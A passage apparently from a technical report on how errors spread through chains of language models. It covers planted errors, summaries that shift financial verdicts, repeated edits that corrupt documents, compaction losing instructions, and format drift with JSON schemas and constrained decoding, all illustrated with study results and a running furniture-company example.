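| LLaMA, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
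| DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it wrote first, but 0.326 and 0.338 when it wrote last. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 0.35 when it wrote second, but 0.286 and 0.304 when it wrote third. Each model scored lower when it could read more earlier answers, so the choice of models does not fully explain the drop.

The choice of the last model also mattered. Moving GPT-5.3 from first place to last lowered the score by about 0.086 on average, and replacing it with LLaMA in last place lowered it by another 0.065. By this rough estimate, position accounts for a little over half of the drop in the main experiment, and the change of model accounts for the rest. The paper does not report how many runs each order had. The first row apparently uses the same order as the main experiment but scored 0.263 instead of 0.272, so small differences between rows mean little.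 Factual accuracy was highest when GPT-5.3 came last, so the best order depends on which measure matters more.

### One planted error, seen by one agent or by all

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran each question twice with the same model, instructions and arrangement of agents, and planted an error in only one of the runs. Any difference between the runs, apart from random variation in the models' answers, therefore came from the planted error. The factual errors were small, fluent edits that changed a name, relation, date or quantity.

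In the *common exposure* condition, every agent that read the shared material received the altered version. In the *localized exposure* condition, only one agent did. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers used three Qwen models to test six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate.

When all agents received the error, accuracy averaged over the six arrangements fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when all agents received the error. In the worst case reported for the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy dropped from 38% to 8%.

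Yu and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a whole system reacts to an error from how each agent reacts. A language model rated how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. With one number per difference, their model looks like this:

input difference = a × difference in the source material + b × difference in the upstream message

output difference = m × input difference

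An agent reduces the error if m is below 1 and magnifies it if m is above 1. The full version tracks four kinds of error and how one kind can lead to another. The researchers estimated the values for each agent separately and applied the formulas along the chain, from the planted error to the final output.

An invented example shows why common exposure is much worse. Three agents work in sequence, each with m = 0.6. The first reads only the source material, and the other two give equal weight to the source material and the upstream message, so a and b are both 0.5. If the planted error has size 1 and all three agents see it, the differences in their outputs are 0.60, 0.48 and 0.44. If only the first agent sees it, they are 0.60, 0.18 and 0.05. The error shrinks faster when only the first agent sees it because the later agents read correct source material, which counteracts the faulty message.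 Under common exposure, their source material contains the same error and reinforces the message at each stage.

The predictions ranked the tested conditions well. The rank correlation between predicted and measured reactions averaged 0.84 (1 is a perfect ranking) across the three models. A simpler method, which predicted the final difference directly from the planted one, reached 0.47. The predicted sizes were only slightly more accurate than the simpler method's, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

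These predictions are about how much the text changes, and a large change does not always make the answer wrong. The model that rated the differences was also told about the planted error and instructed to ignore it, but this information may still have influenced its ratings. All the tested models were from the Qwen family, so the results do not show whether a model from another family would have caught errors that the Qwen models missed.

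### Why the two results differ

The chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested reduced the models' own errors, while the systems that Yu and colleagues tested lost 16 to 27 percentage points of accuracy on average under common exposure, when every agent saw the error. One reason for the difference is that the errors in the first study were in drafts that the next model could rewrite. That model also had the original prompt and had probably been trained on text about photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the common exposure tests, the error was in the material that the agents were supposed to use as evidence. An agent that checked another agent's claim against this material would find the same wrong date in both.

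The kind of error probably matters too. A model may be able to recognise a mistake that another model makes by itself. Yu and colleagues, however, deliberately made small, fluent edits to text that the agents needed for the answer. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, similarly planted plausible but wrong figures in a chain that writes financial reports, whose later stages had no access to the original filings.

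The two studies also measured different things. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, so correcting a few details improved the score even if the most important error remained. Yu and colleagues counted whether the final answer was right, and a single wrong date can make it wrong. Because the studies differ in all these ways and used different models, we cannot tell from them how much each difference contributed.

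Under localized exposure, however, the two studies' results are fairly similar. Most agents still had correct material, and the planted error did little damage. The furniture company's error is natural, since the speech model made it by itself, but it behaves more like a planted error under common exposure. The later stages have only the transcript or texts based on it, so a different model at the offer stage would be no more likely to find the fifteen desks.

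## What is lost when models transcribe, summarise and rewrite

Most of the errors discussed so far were false statements in a model's input. A stage can also mislead the next one by leaving something out, and later models then have nothing to correct. This can happen in transcribing, summarising and rewriting, because each produces a new version of the material and the chain often discards the old one.

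### From speech to a clean sentence

A speech recognition model turns even unclear sound into ordinary words. Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I don't take the blood pressure tablets any more, they made me dizzy", and the model misses the word "don't". The transcript now reads "I take the blood pressure tablets any more, they made me dizzy". A careful reader might notice the odd grammar, which is the only clue to the mistake. A second model then removes that clue by writing a grammatical medical note that uses the right terms: "Takes antihypertensive medication. Reports dizziness."

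Speech models can also invent whole phrases. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested a 2023 version of OpenAI's speech model Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence.

The model that writes the note also adds errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a note-writing system. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate 3.45%. If hallucinations occurred independently, about one in four twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one. Checking a note against the transcript cannot reveal the speech model's errors, because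 a note that accurately copies a misheard dose will match the transcript. Finding those errors requires the recording, which the tool may not have kept.

### Accurate summaries that change the verdict

A summary can contain no false statements and still lead the next stage to a different conclusion. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* by having one model summarise a financial document and another judge what the summary implied for the company's share price.

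The documents came from the large US companies in the S&P 100 and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They consisted of the sections of 300 quarterly filings where management discusses the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present the results to investors. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to the twenty facts it selected as most important, which left about 4% of the original length.

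Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as judges. Each estimated the probabilities of three outcomes for the shares in the next quarter: a loss of more than 5%, a gain of more than 5%, or a result in between. The researchers averaged three readings of each text and took the most probable outcome as the verdict. They compared the verdict on the full document with the verdict on the summary.

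Because a model can give different verdicts on two readings of the same text, the researchers also had the judges reread the full documents. Rereading changed the verdict on 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls, while replacing the document with the summary changed it on 31.5% and 24.9%. Summaries from the three other models the researchers tried also changed verdicts more than twice as often as rereading did.

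Some summarisers made the judges' verdicts on a company more pessimistic, and others made them more optimistic. On average, switching from one summariser to another left the verdict unchanged for only about 75% of documents. Replacing the summarising model may therefore change the decisions made at a later stage, even if that stage itself stays the same.

These percentages measure changes in the verdict, which are not necessarily errors. Lee and colleagues used the verdict on the full document as the standard, but in this experiment they did not check whether it predicted the share price correctly. They also used models as judges, so the results do not show how often a human analyst would reach a different verdict.

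### The missing qualifications

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues had a model split each document into single facts and sort them into three groups. *Headline* facts give the main message, such as a rise in revenue. *Context* facts affect how to read a headline, for example that the rise came from one large, one-off order. The rest is *boilerplate*, such as descriptions of the company or of accounting rules.

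Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. The earnings calls were shorter, so a larger share of their facts fitted into twenty points and the summaries kept most of the context.

The researchers then added the missing context facts back to the summaries that had changed a verdict. This restored the original verdict for 37% of the filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts, as a control, restored it for 16% to 19%. Lengthening the summary therefore restores some verdicts whatever facts are added, and the context itself accounts for roughly 20 percentage points. The evidence from calls is weaker, with 33% restored by context and 19% to 27% by the other facts. Most changed verdicts stayed changed even with the context restored, so missing qualifications are only part of the explanation.

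Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, describe the same tendency more generally, saying that compression drops exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first and keeps the broad pattern. The researchers in the financial study fixed the length of the summaries, but models that choose the length themselves may not do much better. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summary length hardly depended on input length in four models of different sizes, so a longer document loses a larger share of its content.

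In the furniture company's chain, the remark about the fifteen employees is a context fact, and a summary that omits it is still accurate.

### Better instructions and a second summary

Lee and colleagues tried several ways of writing better summaries, all of which produced texts about 4% to 5% as long as the original.

| What the judge read | Filings with a changed verdict | Calls with a changed verdict |
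|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summaries of separate parts, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Summaries by two models, merged by a model | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary that keeps qualifications | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, after a check | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The largest gain on filings came from changing the instruction. Under the new instruction, the model had to keep the comparison or caveat needed to interpret a number. The instruction also described the decision the next stage would make. In most chains, a developer could do the same with little effort, since they usually know the next stage's task in advance.

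The method in the last row had two models write summaries with this instruction. An agent then checked the points where the summaries differed against the original and chose the better-supported one. In one call, for example, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin described the missile defence programme Golden Dome as an opportunity they could not yet quantify. One summary called it a main source of new growth, while the other kept the reservation. The agent chose the second. It led one of the judges to the same neutral verdict as the full transcript, while the first would have led that judge to an optimistic one.

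The agent had to choose one summary and leave it unchanged. In early trials, its edits tended to disrupt the context that the summaries had preserved. The method cost $9.07 for the filings, while a single summary with the better instruction cost $8.06. The two did not differ by a statistically significant amount in how many verdicts they changed, so most of the benefit came from the instruction. Dropping individual words that a smaller model rated as uninformative, a common way to shorten inputs, did worst and changed 41% to 60% of verdicts.

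Even the best method changed the verdict on about one document in five, roughly three times as often as rereading did. Allowing up to forty points instead of twenty brought the judges' probabilities closer to those for the full document, but verdicts still changed much more often than with rereading.

A changed verdict can also be an improvement. Lee and colleagues tested the method with the check in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. Compared with forecasts from the full documents, the correlation with actual returns was 8.3% higher using the method's summaries and about 12.5% lower using plain summaries. The improvement may have come from leaving out distracting material. In everyday use, the system goes back to the original document when the check cannot settle a discrepancy.

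### Twenty edits by the same model

Many chains repeatedly edit one document instead of summarising it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this on real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens from 52 fields, ranging from accounting to music notation.

Every edit in their test came with a second instruction that reversed it. For example, a model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original document after both steps, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the first and last versions, without knowing what a correct intermediate version looks like.

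Each run consisted of ten round trips, or 20 edits. The same model made every edit in a run, but it started a new session each time and received only the current files and some related documents it did not need. A separate program for each field compared the contents, so a recipe lost no points if 200 g of butter became 0.2 kg but lost points if it became 800 g.

On average, the 19 models had lost or damaged about half the content by the end. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Across all 52 fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' threshold of 98% in only 11. Models generally did better on documents with a repetitive, formal structure than on prose. Laban and colleagues link this to training, because software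 can automatically check whether code works.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. For the two Claude models, deletions accounted for only about a quarter of the loss. Alterations are harder to spot than deletions because the document keeps its length and seems complete.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers' later comments on the experiment, describes it as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that many real systems do check, and that the score doesn't measure whether the edits were useful. However, models carried out about one in six edits only partly, which may have made those edits easier to reverse and the scores too high. The score rose from 14.7% for the tested version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for that of GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later,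 so newer models probably lose less.

### Why the loss slows down

Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8% of the content in the first round trip, and its score after ten was 80.9%. If every round trip had preserved the same share as the first, 72% (0.968¹⁰) would have been left.

| Round trips | Measured score | Score at a constant rate | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 6.5% |
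| 2 | 93.5% | 93.7% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 87.8% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 83.9% | 82.3% | 32.1% |
| 8 | 81.2% | 77.1% | 36.2% |
| 10 | 80.9% | 72.2% | 38.1% |

The measured score stays within two points of the constant rate for six round trips, and then the losses almost stop. This is probably partly because each document had only five to ten different edits, so many of the later round trips repeated earlier ones. To check the effect of repetition, Laban and colleagues had four models apply a single edit ten times. GPT-5.4 ended at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. The researchers therefore expect ten different edits would do more damage than they measured.

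Repeated edits can't explain everything, though. Claude Opus 4.6 preserved 94.2% in the first round trip. At a constant rate, that would leave 74% after five, but it scored 79.5%, before any document had undergone the same edit twice. The mix of documents probably matters here, as it did for the furniture company's clear and noisy calls. If half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 6.4% of what remained in every round trip, the average would start at Gemini's 96.8% but reach 76% after ten round trips, instead of the 72% expected at a constant rate, even though each document's loss rate never changed.

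Damage can also prevent further damage. Some later edits became impossible because the parts of the document they referred to no longer existed.

The losses were very uneven. The last column of the table counts runs that lost at least ten points in a single round trip. These large losses made up 86% of the content Gemini lost, but 62% of its runs never had one. A user who finds the first few edits perfect has therefore learned little about the twentieth. The average after one round trip is also a poor guide to later losses. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both averaged about 91% at that point, but ended at 48.3% and 64.1% respectively.

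In longer runs, the losses continued at a slower pace. After 100 edits, GPT-5.4 had fallen to 58.7%.

### Editing without rewriting

A model that writes out a whole document to change one part of it can damage any line. This helps explain why, in tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% on those of about 10,000.

Giving four GPT models basic tools lowered their scores by another six points on average, even though such tools let an agent replace a single phrase or run a short program and leave the rest of the file alone. The older models in particular seldom ran code and mostly wrote the files out by hand. Better tools might have given better results. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents that edit office documents, found that agents often made the requested change but broke something else in the file, such as a formula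 or a heading structure.

Another approach is to let the model decide what to change and have ordinary software make the edit. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) applies this to configuration files, where a misplaced line can disrupt a running service. The model specifies the setting and its new value, and a program finds the right place in the file.

The paper also tested a common alternative, in which the model writes a list of changed lines for a program to insert. A strict program produced the correct file for only 2.7% of these lists, mostly because the model had given the wrong line numbers. A second program, which ignored the numbers and searched for the surrounding text, raised this to 67.5% and put nothing in the wrong place. A third, more tolerant program accepted 96.4% of the lists but put about one in seven in the wrong place without any warning. The second program is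 safer for a chain, because its failures are visible rejections rather than misplaced edits that may go unnoticed. Lists of changes suit edits with a definite location, but they can't produce a summary, which has to be new text.

### A hundred translations

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied much longer chains of rewriting. They had small models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, using only the previous round's text each time.

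One text was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the second language, in the tenth version a bus was fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. The number survived all 100 rounds, so a check for "50,000" alone would have missed the changes in its currency and meaning.

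Translation through French, German or Dutch preserved most facts for much longer than translation through Thai or Chinese, probably because the models had seen less Thai and Chinese text during training. When each round went through both French and Thai and the researchers used a mix of two models, after ten rounds the original text supported only about 6% of the statements in the output.

Using different models did not reliably reduce distortion. With French, a mix of Llama and Mistral distorted the texts more than either model alone. With Thai, the mix distorted them less than Mistral but more than Llama. A different model may detect a false statement about photosynthesis, but it cannot determine from the altered text whether a news report was originally about a lorry or a bus.

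Two simple measures reduced the damage: a stricter instruction not to add, omit or change any detail, and a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature close to zero, the text lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. With almost no randomness, a model translates the same text the same way each time, so once a round returns the text it was given, every later round does too. Laban and colleagues saw similarly small losses when models repeated one edit, but a chain of different tasks does not stabilise in this way.

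The models in this study had only seven to nine billion parameters, and few people translate a text 100 times, so the study is more useful for showing how details change than for predicting how much a current model would lose in three or four stages.

### Summaries written from summaries

A summary may become the input for the next summary. This happens routinely in long tasks because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. When an agent's record of its work gets too long, the software has a model summarise it, deletes the record and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*, and it can turn even an agent that works alone into a chain with handoffs. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the instruction that OpenAI's coding tool Codex uses for compaction: "Create a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume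 the task."

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss from such summaries in 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents each played one round and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The rules fitted into a note of that length, and agents that received the designer's version almost always won, so any shortfall came from what the agents wrote rather than from the length limit.

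Liu then varied what the writer of the note could see and what the next agent received. The table shows the results for GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten games where it lost most from the handoffs. Scores run from 0 to 5 and are averages over the last four of the eight rounds.

| What the player received | What the writer of the note had seen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A note | The previous note and one round | 1.65 |
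| A note | The full record of all rounds so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, as one agent played all eight rounds | No note | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm as long as the new one received the full record. Compressing the record into a note reduced performance, and writing each note from the previous note reduced it more than twice as much. Letting the note writer see the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from the games with the largest losses. Games that a model could work out within two rounds showed almost no loss. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.77 with ordinary notes and 4.16 with notes written from the full record.

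When a note from GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time. But the next note added a missing rule only 14% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 16% of the time. Some rules became clear only when a player could compare several rounds. Early players didn't know which observations would matter and left important ones out of their notes, so later players had nothing to compare.

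Telling the writers to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. Lengthening the note to 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the writers had room for observations they could not yet explain.

Summaries of real programming work also lose things unevenly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The rules appeared only in the first message. Although the instruction for the summaries was to keep constraints, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex.

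Yet frequent summaries hardly affected the scores on this task, because the agents could reread their own program files. The rules were not in those files, so the agents could not recover them once a summary had dropped them. In 44 sessions between real users and a coding agent, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. A company that judges its chain of models by the finished product could miss this kind of loss.

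### Passing on the original

Liu's results suggest keeping the full record and using it to write the next summary. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues for this on theoretical grounds. A system that keeps raw copies can recover a dropped detail that turns out to matter, while one that keeps only summaries loses more each time it summarises again.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes agents that save their research results as files and send only a short reference to the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates them. The orchestrator can then open the original result instead of relying on a retelling. This also avoids copying long texts from one agent's input to the next. The article doesn't measure how many errors this method prevents.

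A stored original only helps if a later stage reads it. Salle and colleagues saved each agent's full history to a file before every summary and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve any model's scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one set of tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. In Liu's games, the record was already in the writer's input, so the writer did not have to decide to look for it. Reading the original does not guarantee a correct result, since the models that Gong and colleagues tested sometimes followed a wrong draft even when they had the right evidence in their input.

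Passing on everything can also make the results worse. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% after 20 edits when its input included unneeded documents, and 77.8% without them. A developer therefore has to choose which originals to pass on. For the furniture company, the transcript is a good choice to give the model that writes the offer, because it is short and mentions the fifteen employees. If the customer had never mentioned the employees, the transcript would contain only the wrong number, and someone would have to go back to the recording.

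## Format drift and structured handoffs

*Format drift* is a change in the structure, units, labels or conventions of an output that makes the next stage misread it. This can happen even when the output keeps every fact. It causes the most trouble when ordinary software reads a model's output, because a program may not recognize "fifteen" and "15" as the same number, as a person would.

### Three ways to get the spreadsheet wrong

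Suppose the furniture company's speech model transcribed the customer correctly this time, so the offer is for fifteen desks at €400 each, or €6,000 in total. The last model has to return these three values, which a program copies into the spreadsheet. Developers usually ask for JSON, a text notation that pairs each label with a value. The correct output is `{"quantity": 15, "unit_price": 400, "total": 6000}`.

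| Output | What is wrong | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `Sure! The values are 15, 400 and 6000.` | It is not JSON | The program stops with an error |
| `{"quantity": "fifteen", "unit_price": 400}` | The quantity is a word and the total is missing | A check against the agreed structure rejects it |
| `{"quantity": 15, "unit_price": 400, "total": 7140}` | The total includes 19% sales tax, but the column is for totals before tax | The program enters 7,140 |

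The tax error goes unnoticed because 7,140 is a number in a field for numbers. Other misunderstandings go unnoticed for the same reason. A German offer dated 03/04 means 3 April, but an American program reads it as 4 March. Germans write six thousand as "6.000", which software that expects English notation reads as six. If the salesperson has not yet decided on a discount, the model leaves that field empty, and the spreadsheet treats it as zero. A check can catch these errors only if it accounts for what the values mean.

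Models now usually return output in the required structure, but they often fill it with wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, had 21 models fill in JSON forms from different kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages, 19 of the models returned unreadable JSON less than 2% of the time, and the median model matched the required structure in 97.5% of cases. But the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right.

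The best model got 23.7% right on meeting transcripts, although the transcripts contained no speech recognition errors. In one meeting, participants discussed customers aged "15 to 35 years" and a model entered "25 to 35". However, the scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American", and it penalised correct items in a different order. The top result on the meetings was 46.4% under a softer score that gave credit for overlapping words.

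Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open models on 300 invented restaurant orders. With the structure enforced, every output was valid, but the best model got only 81.3% of the orders completely right. One customer wanted two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and a model ordered two with avocado. Another customer wanted no dairy but asked for cheese sauce on the fries, and the same model accepted the order instead of rejecting it. For 41.7% of all orders, the weakest model accepted the order when it should have refused it or asked a question.

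### How software enforces a format

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the structure an output must have. For the spreadsheet, it requires a whole number for the quantity and numbers for the price and total. A developer can put the schema in the model's instructions and check the output against it afterwards. *Constrained decoding* prevents the model from writing anything that breaks the schema.

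A language model produces text one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. At each step, the software uses the schema to work out which tokens could come next in a valid output. It sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The model then chooses from the tokens that are left.

Suppose the model has just written `"quantity": ` and, for simplicity, each option is a single token:

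| Next token | Model's probability | Valid? | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.25 |
| fifteen | 0.40 | No | 0 |

The probabilities of the valid options add up to 0.60, so the software divides each by 0.60. This makes both the right number and the wrong one more likely, and 15 remains three times as likely as 50.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use this step in *Constrained Decoding* to prove that enforcing a format cannot lower the chance of a correct answer, provided that the schema permits that answer and that the instructions and the model's reasoning are the same with and without enforcement. Under these conditions, the correct answer's probability is only ever divided by numbers no greater than one, so it cannot fall. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, which is reasonable if a program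 reads the output, although a person would accept "fifteen".

If the schema excludes the right answer, the model has to give a wrong one. For example, if a colour field allows only oak and white, an order for grey desks will come out as oak or white. A required field can also lead a model to invent a value that the offer doesn't contain, unless the schema lets the model mark the field as unknown. An output that reaches its length limit may break off before the JSON is complete.

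*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) points out that the method also looks only one token ahead, so it can lead a model into a valid but poor continuation. When GPT-5.4-nano had to answer maths problems in XML format, its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The model had no such problem with JSON, probably because its developers had trained it mainly on that format.

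### Do strict formats lower the quality of answers?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned considerably worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. It found the opposite on some classification tasks, perhaps because the format limited the model to the possible answers.

Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. In one of the disputed tasks, a model had to join the last letters of four names. The instructions for the structured version included "use the tool", but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt reran three tasks with one of the original models and better-matched instructions. Accuracy with the format enforced was 78% versus 77% without it on one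 task, 77% versus 73% on another, and 44% versus 41% on the third. These differences are small and come from a single small model, but they show that the instructions could account for much of the original result.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open models averaged 61.5% on reasoning tasks when they answered freely. Their average fell to 57.3% when they were asked for a format and to 55.7% when the format was also enforced, so most of the loss came from the request. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when asked for a format.

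Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reached a very different result for Haiku. On 100 difficult maths problems, its accuracy fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5% with JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Fan's format was much more demanding because the model had to restate the problem, list the known values, explain its approach and verify every step, all in separate fields. Haiku often ran out of space before it finished, which explains much of its loss. However, GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when it had enough space.

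To check whether the extra work caused the drop, Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Haiku then scored 80.7%, so most of its loss came from the JSON format rather than the longer instructions. Stronger models may also lose some accuracy. On competition maths, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven problems out of 133.

Both studies found that models do better when they solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, it significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them in two. But if a second model call does the formatting, it adds a handoff where a value can change.

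Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with identical instructions and found that enforcing the format maintained or improved accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rose from 86.8% to 89.9% on the last-letter task. The later studies suggest that enforcing a simple format does little harm to accuracy, but that making a model reason inside an elaborate one can lower it a lot. The furniture company's last model only has to copy three numbers, so enforcement should not reduce its accuracy.

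### When the model changes but the instructions stay the same

A handoff that works today may fail after a vendor replaces a model. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), vendors retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so even a company happy with its chain eventually has to change it. The new model may be better on average and still fail on items the old one handled correctly.

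Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these cases *negative flips* and count them in open models with seven to nine billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old models each solved 43 to 125, and their updated versions failed 10 to 17 of those, which was at least 8% in every update. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random variation does not explain the flips. Larger models may fail a smaller share of the problems they used to solve.

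Updates are particularly risky for requirements that the developer never wrote down. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements, such as giving a summary at the beginning, for three tasks in *What Prompts Don't Say*. Models met many of them without being asked, especially those about format, so a developer has little reason to include them in the instructions. But across updates of GPT-4o and Llama, results got worse in 22.9% of the cases studied, and large drops were almost twice as common for unwritten requirements as for written ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. If the furniture company's model has always written dates with the day first, the developer may not realise that the chain depends on that order.

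In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 requests by hand on seven versions of Claude and saw several kinds of format drift. Some versions added explanations when asked for only code, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of labels. Others returned empty JSON, which a program can read but contains none of the data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, under the same model name. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the vendor, but with so few runs the difference could also be chance.

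Moving instructions from one vendor's model to another's carries a similar risk. The results vary widely:

- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in a prompt as far as one model allowed, and then gave the prompt to five other models. The version shortened for Gemma-2-9B worked 96.7% of the time on average, but the one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised instructions between models and found that accuracy changed by −1.4% on average.
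- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), instructions tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but less, and in a few cases they did worse than the untuned version.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found significant improvements in four models that received instructions optimised for others.

Most instructions seem to work reasonably well when moved to a new model, but a few fail completely. A developer can find out which ones fail by running the old instructions on the new model with examples whose correct output is known. The test also has to include the next stage, because a change that looks harmless in one model's output may cause errors in the program that reads it.

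### Plain and structured handoffs compared

Most of these experiments examine a single model. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested whether better-organised handoffs improve a whole chain. A *planner* proposed an answer, an *executor* solved the problem after seeing that answer, and a *critic* reviewed the result. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which the paper calls 3.5 in one place and 4 in others.

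The questions were all multiple-choice, with 127 about Python code (PythonIO), 263 from standardised exams (AGIEval) and 283 about logic (LogiQA). In the plain chains, each model received the question and the current answer and returned a single letter. In the structured chains, the models had fixed roles and passed on their outputs in a consistent, validated format, and the critic received both earlier outputs. Software also recorded which stage introduced or repaired an error.

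The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, first with plain and then with structured handoffs.

| Planner, executor, critic | PythonIO | AGIEval | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 73.2 → 89.0 | 57.4 → 77.2 | 71.5 → 71.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 99.2 → 99.2 | 81.4 → 90.9 | 79.6 → 80.6 |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 63.8 → 96.9 | 89.0 → 86.7 | 78.5 → 79.9 |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 61.4 → 97.6 | 89.0 → 89.7 | 79.6 → 79.5 |
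| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 99.2 → 98.4 | 91.3 → 90.5 | 82.8 → 83.4 |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 71.7 → 99.2 | 87.1 → 92.4 | 81.3 → 83.8 |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 71.7 → 98.4 | 91.3 → 92.4 | 78.5 → 82.3 |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 99.2 → 99.2 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 81.3 → 85.2 |

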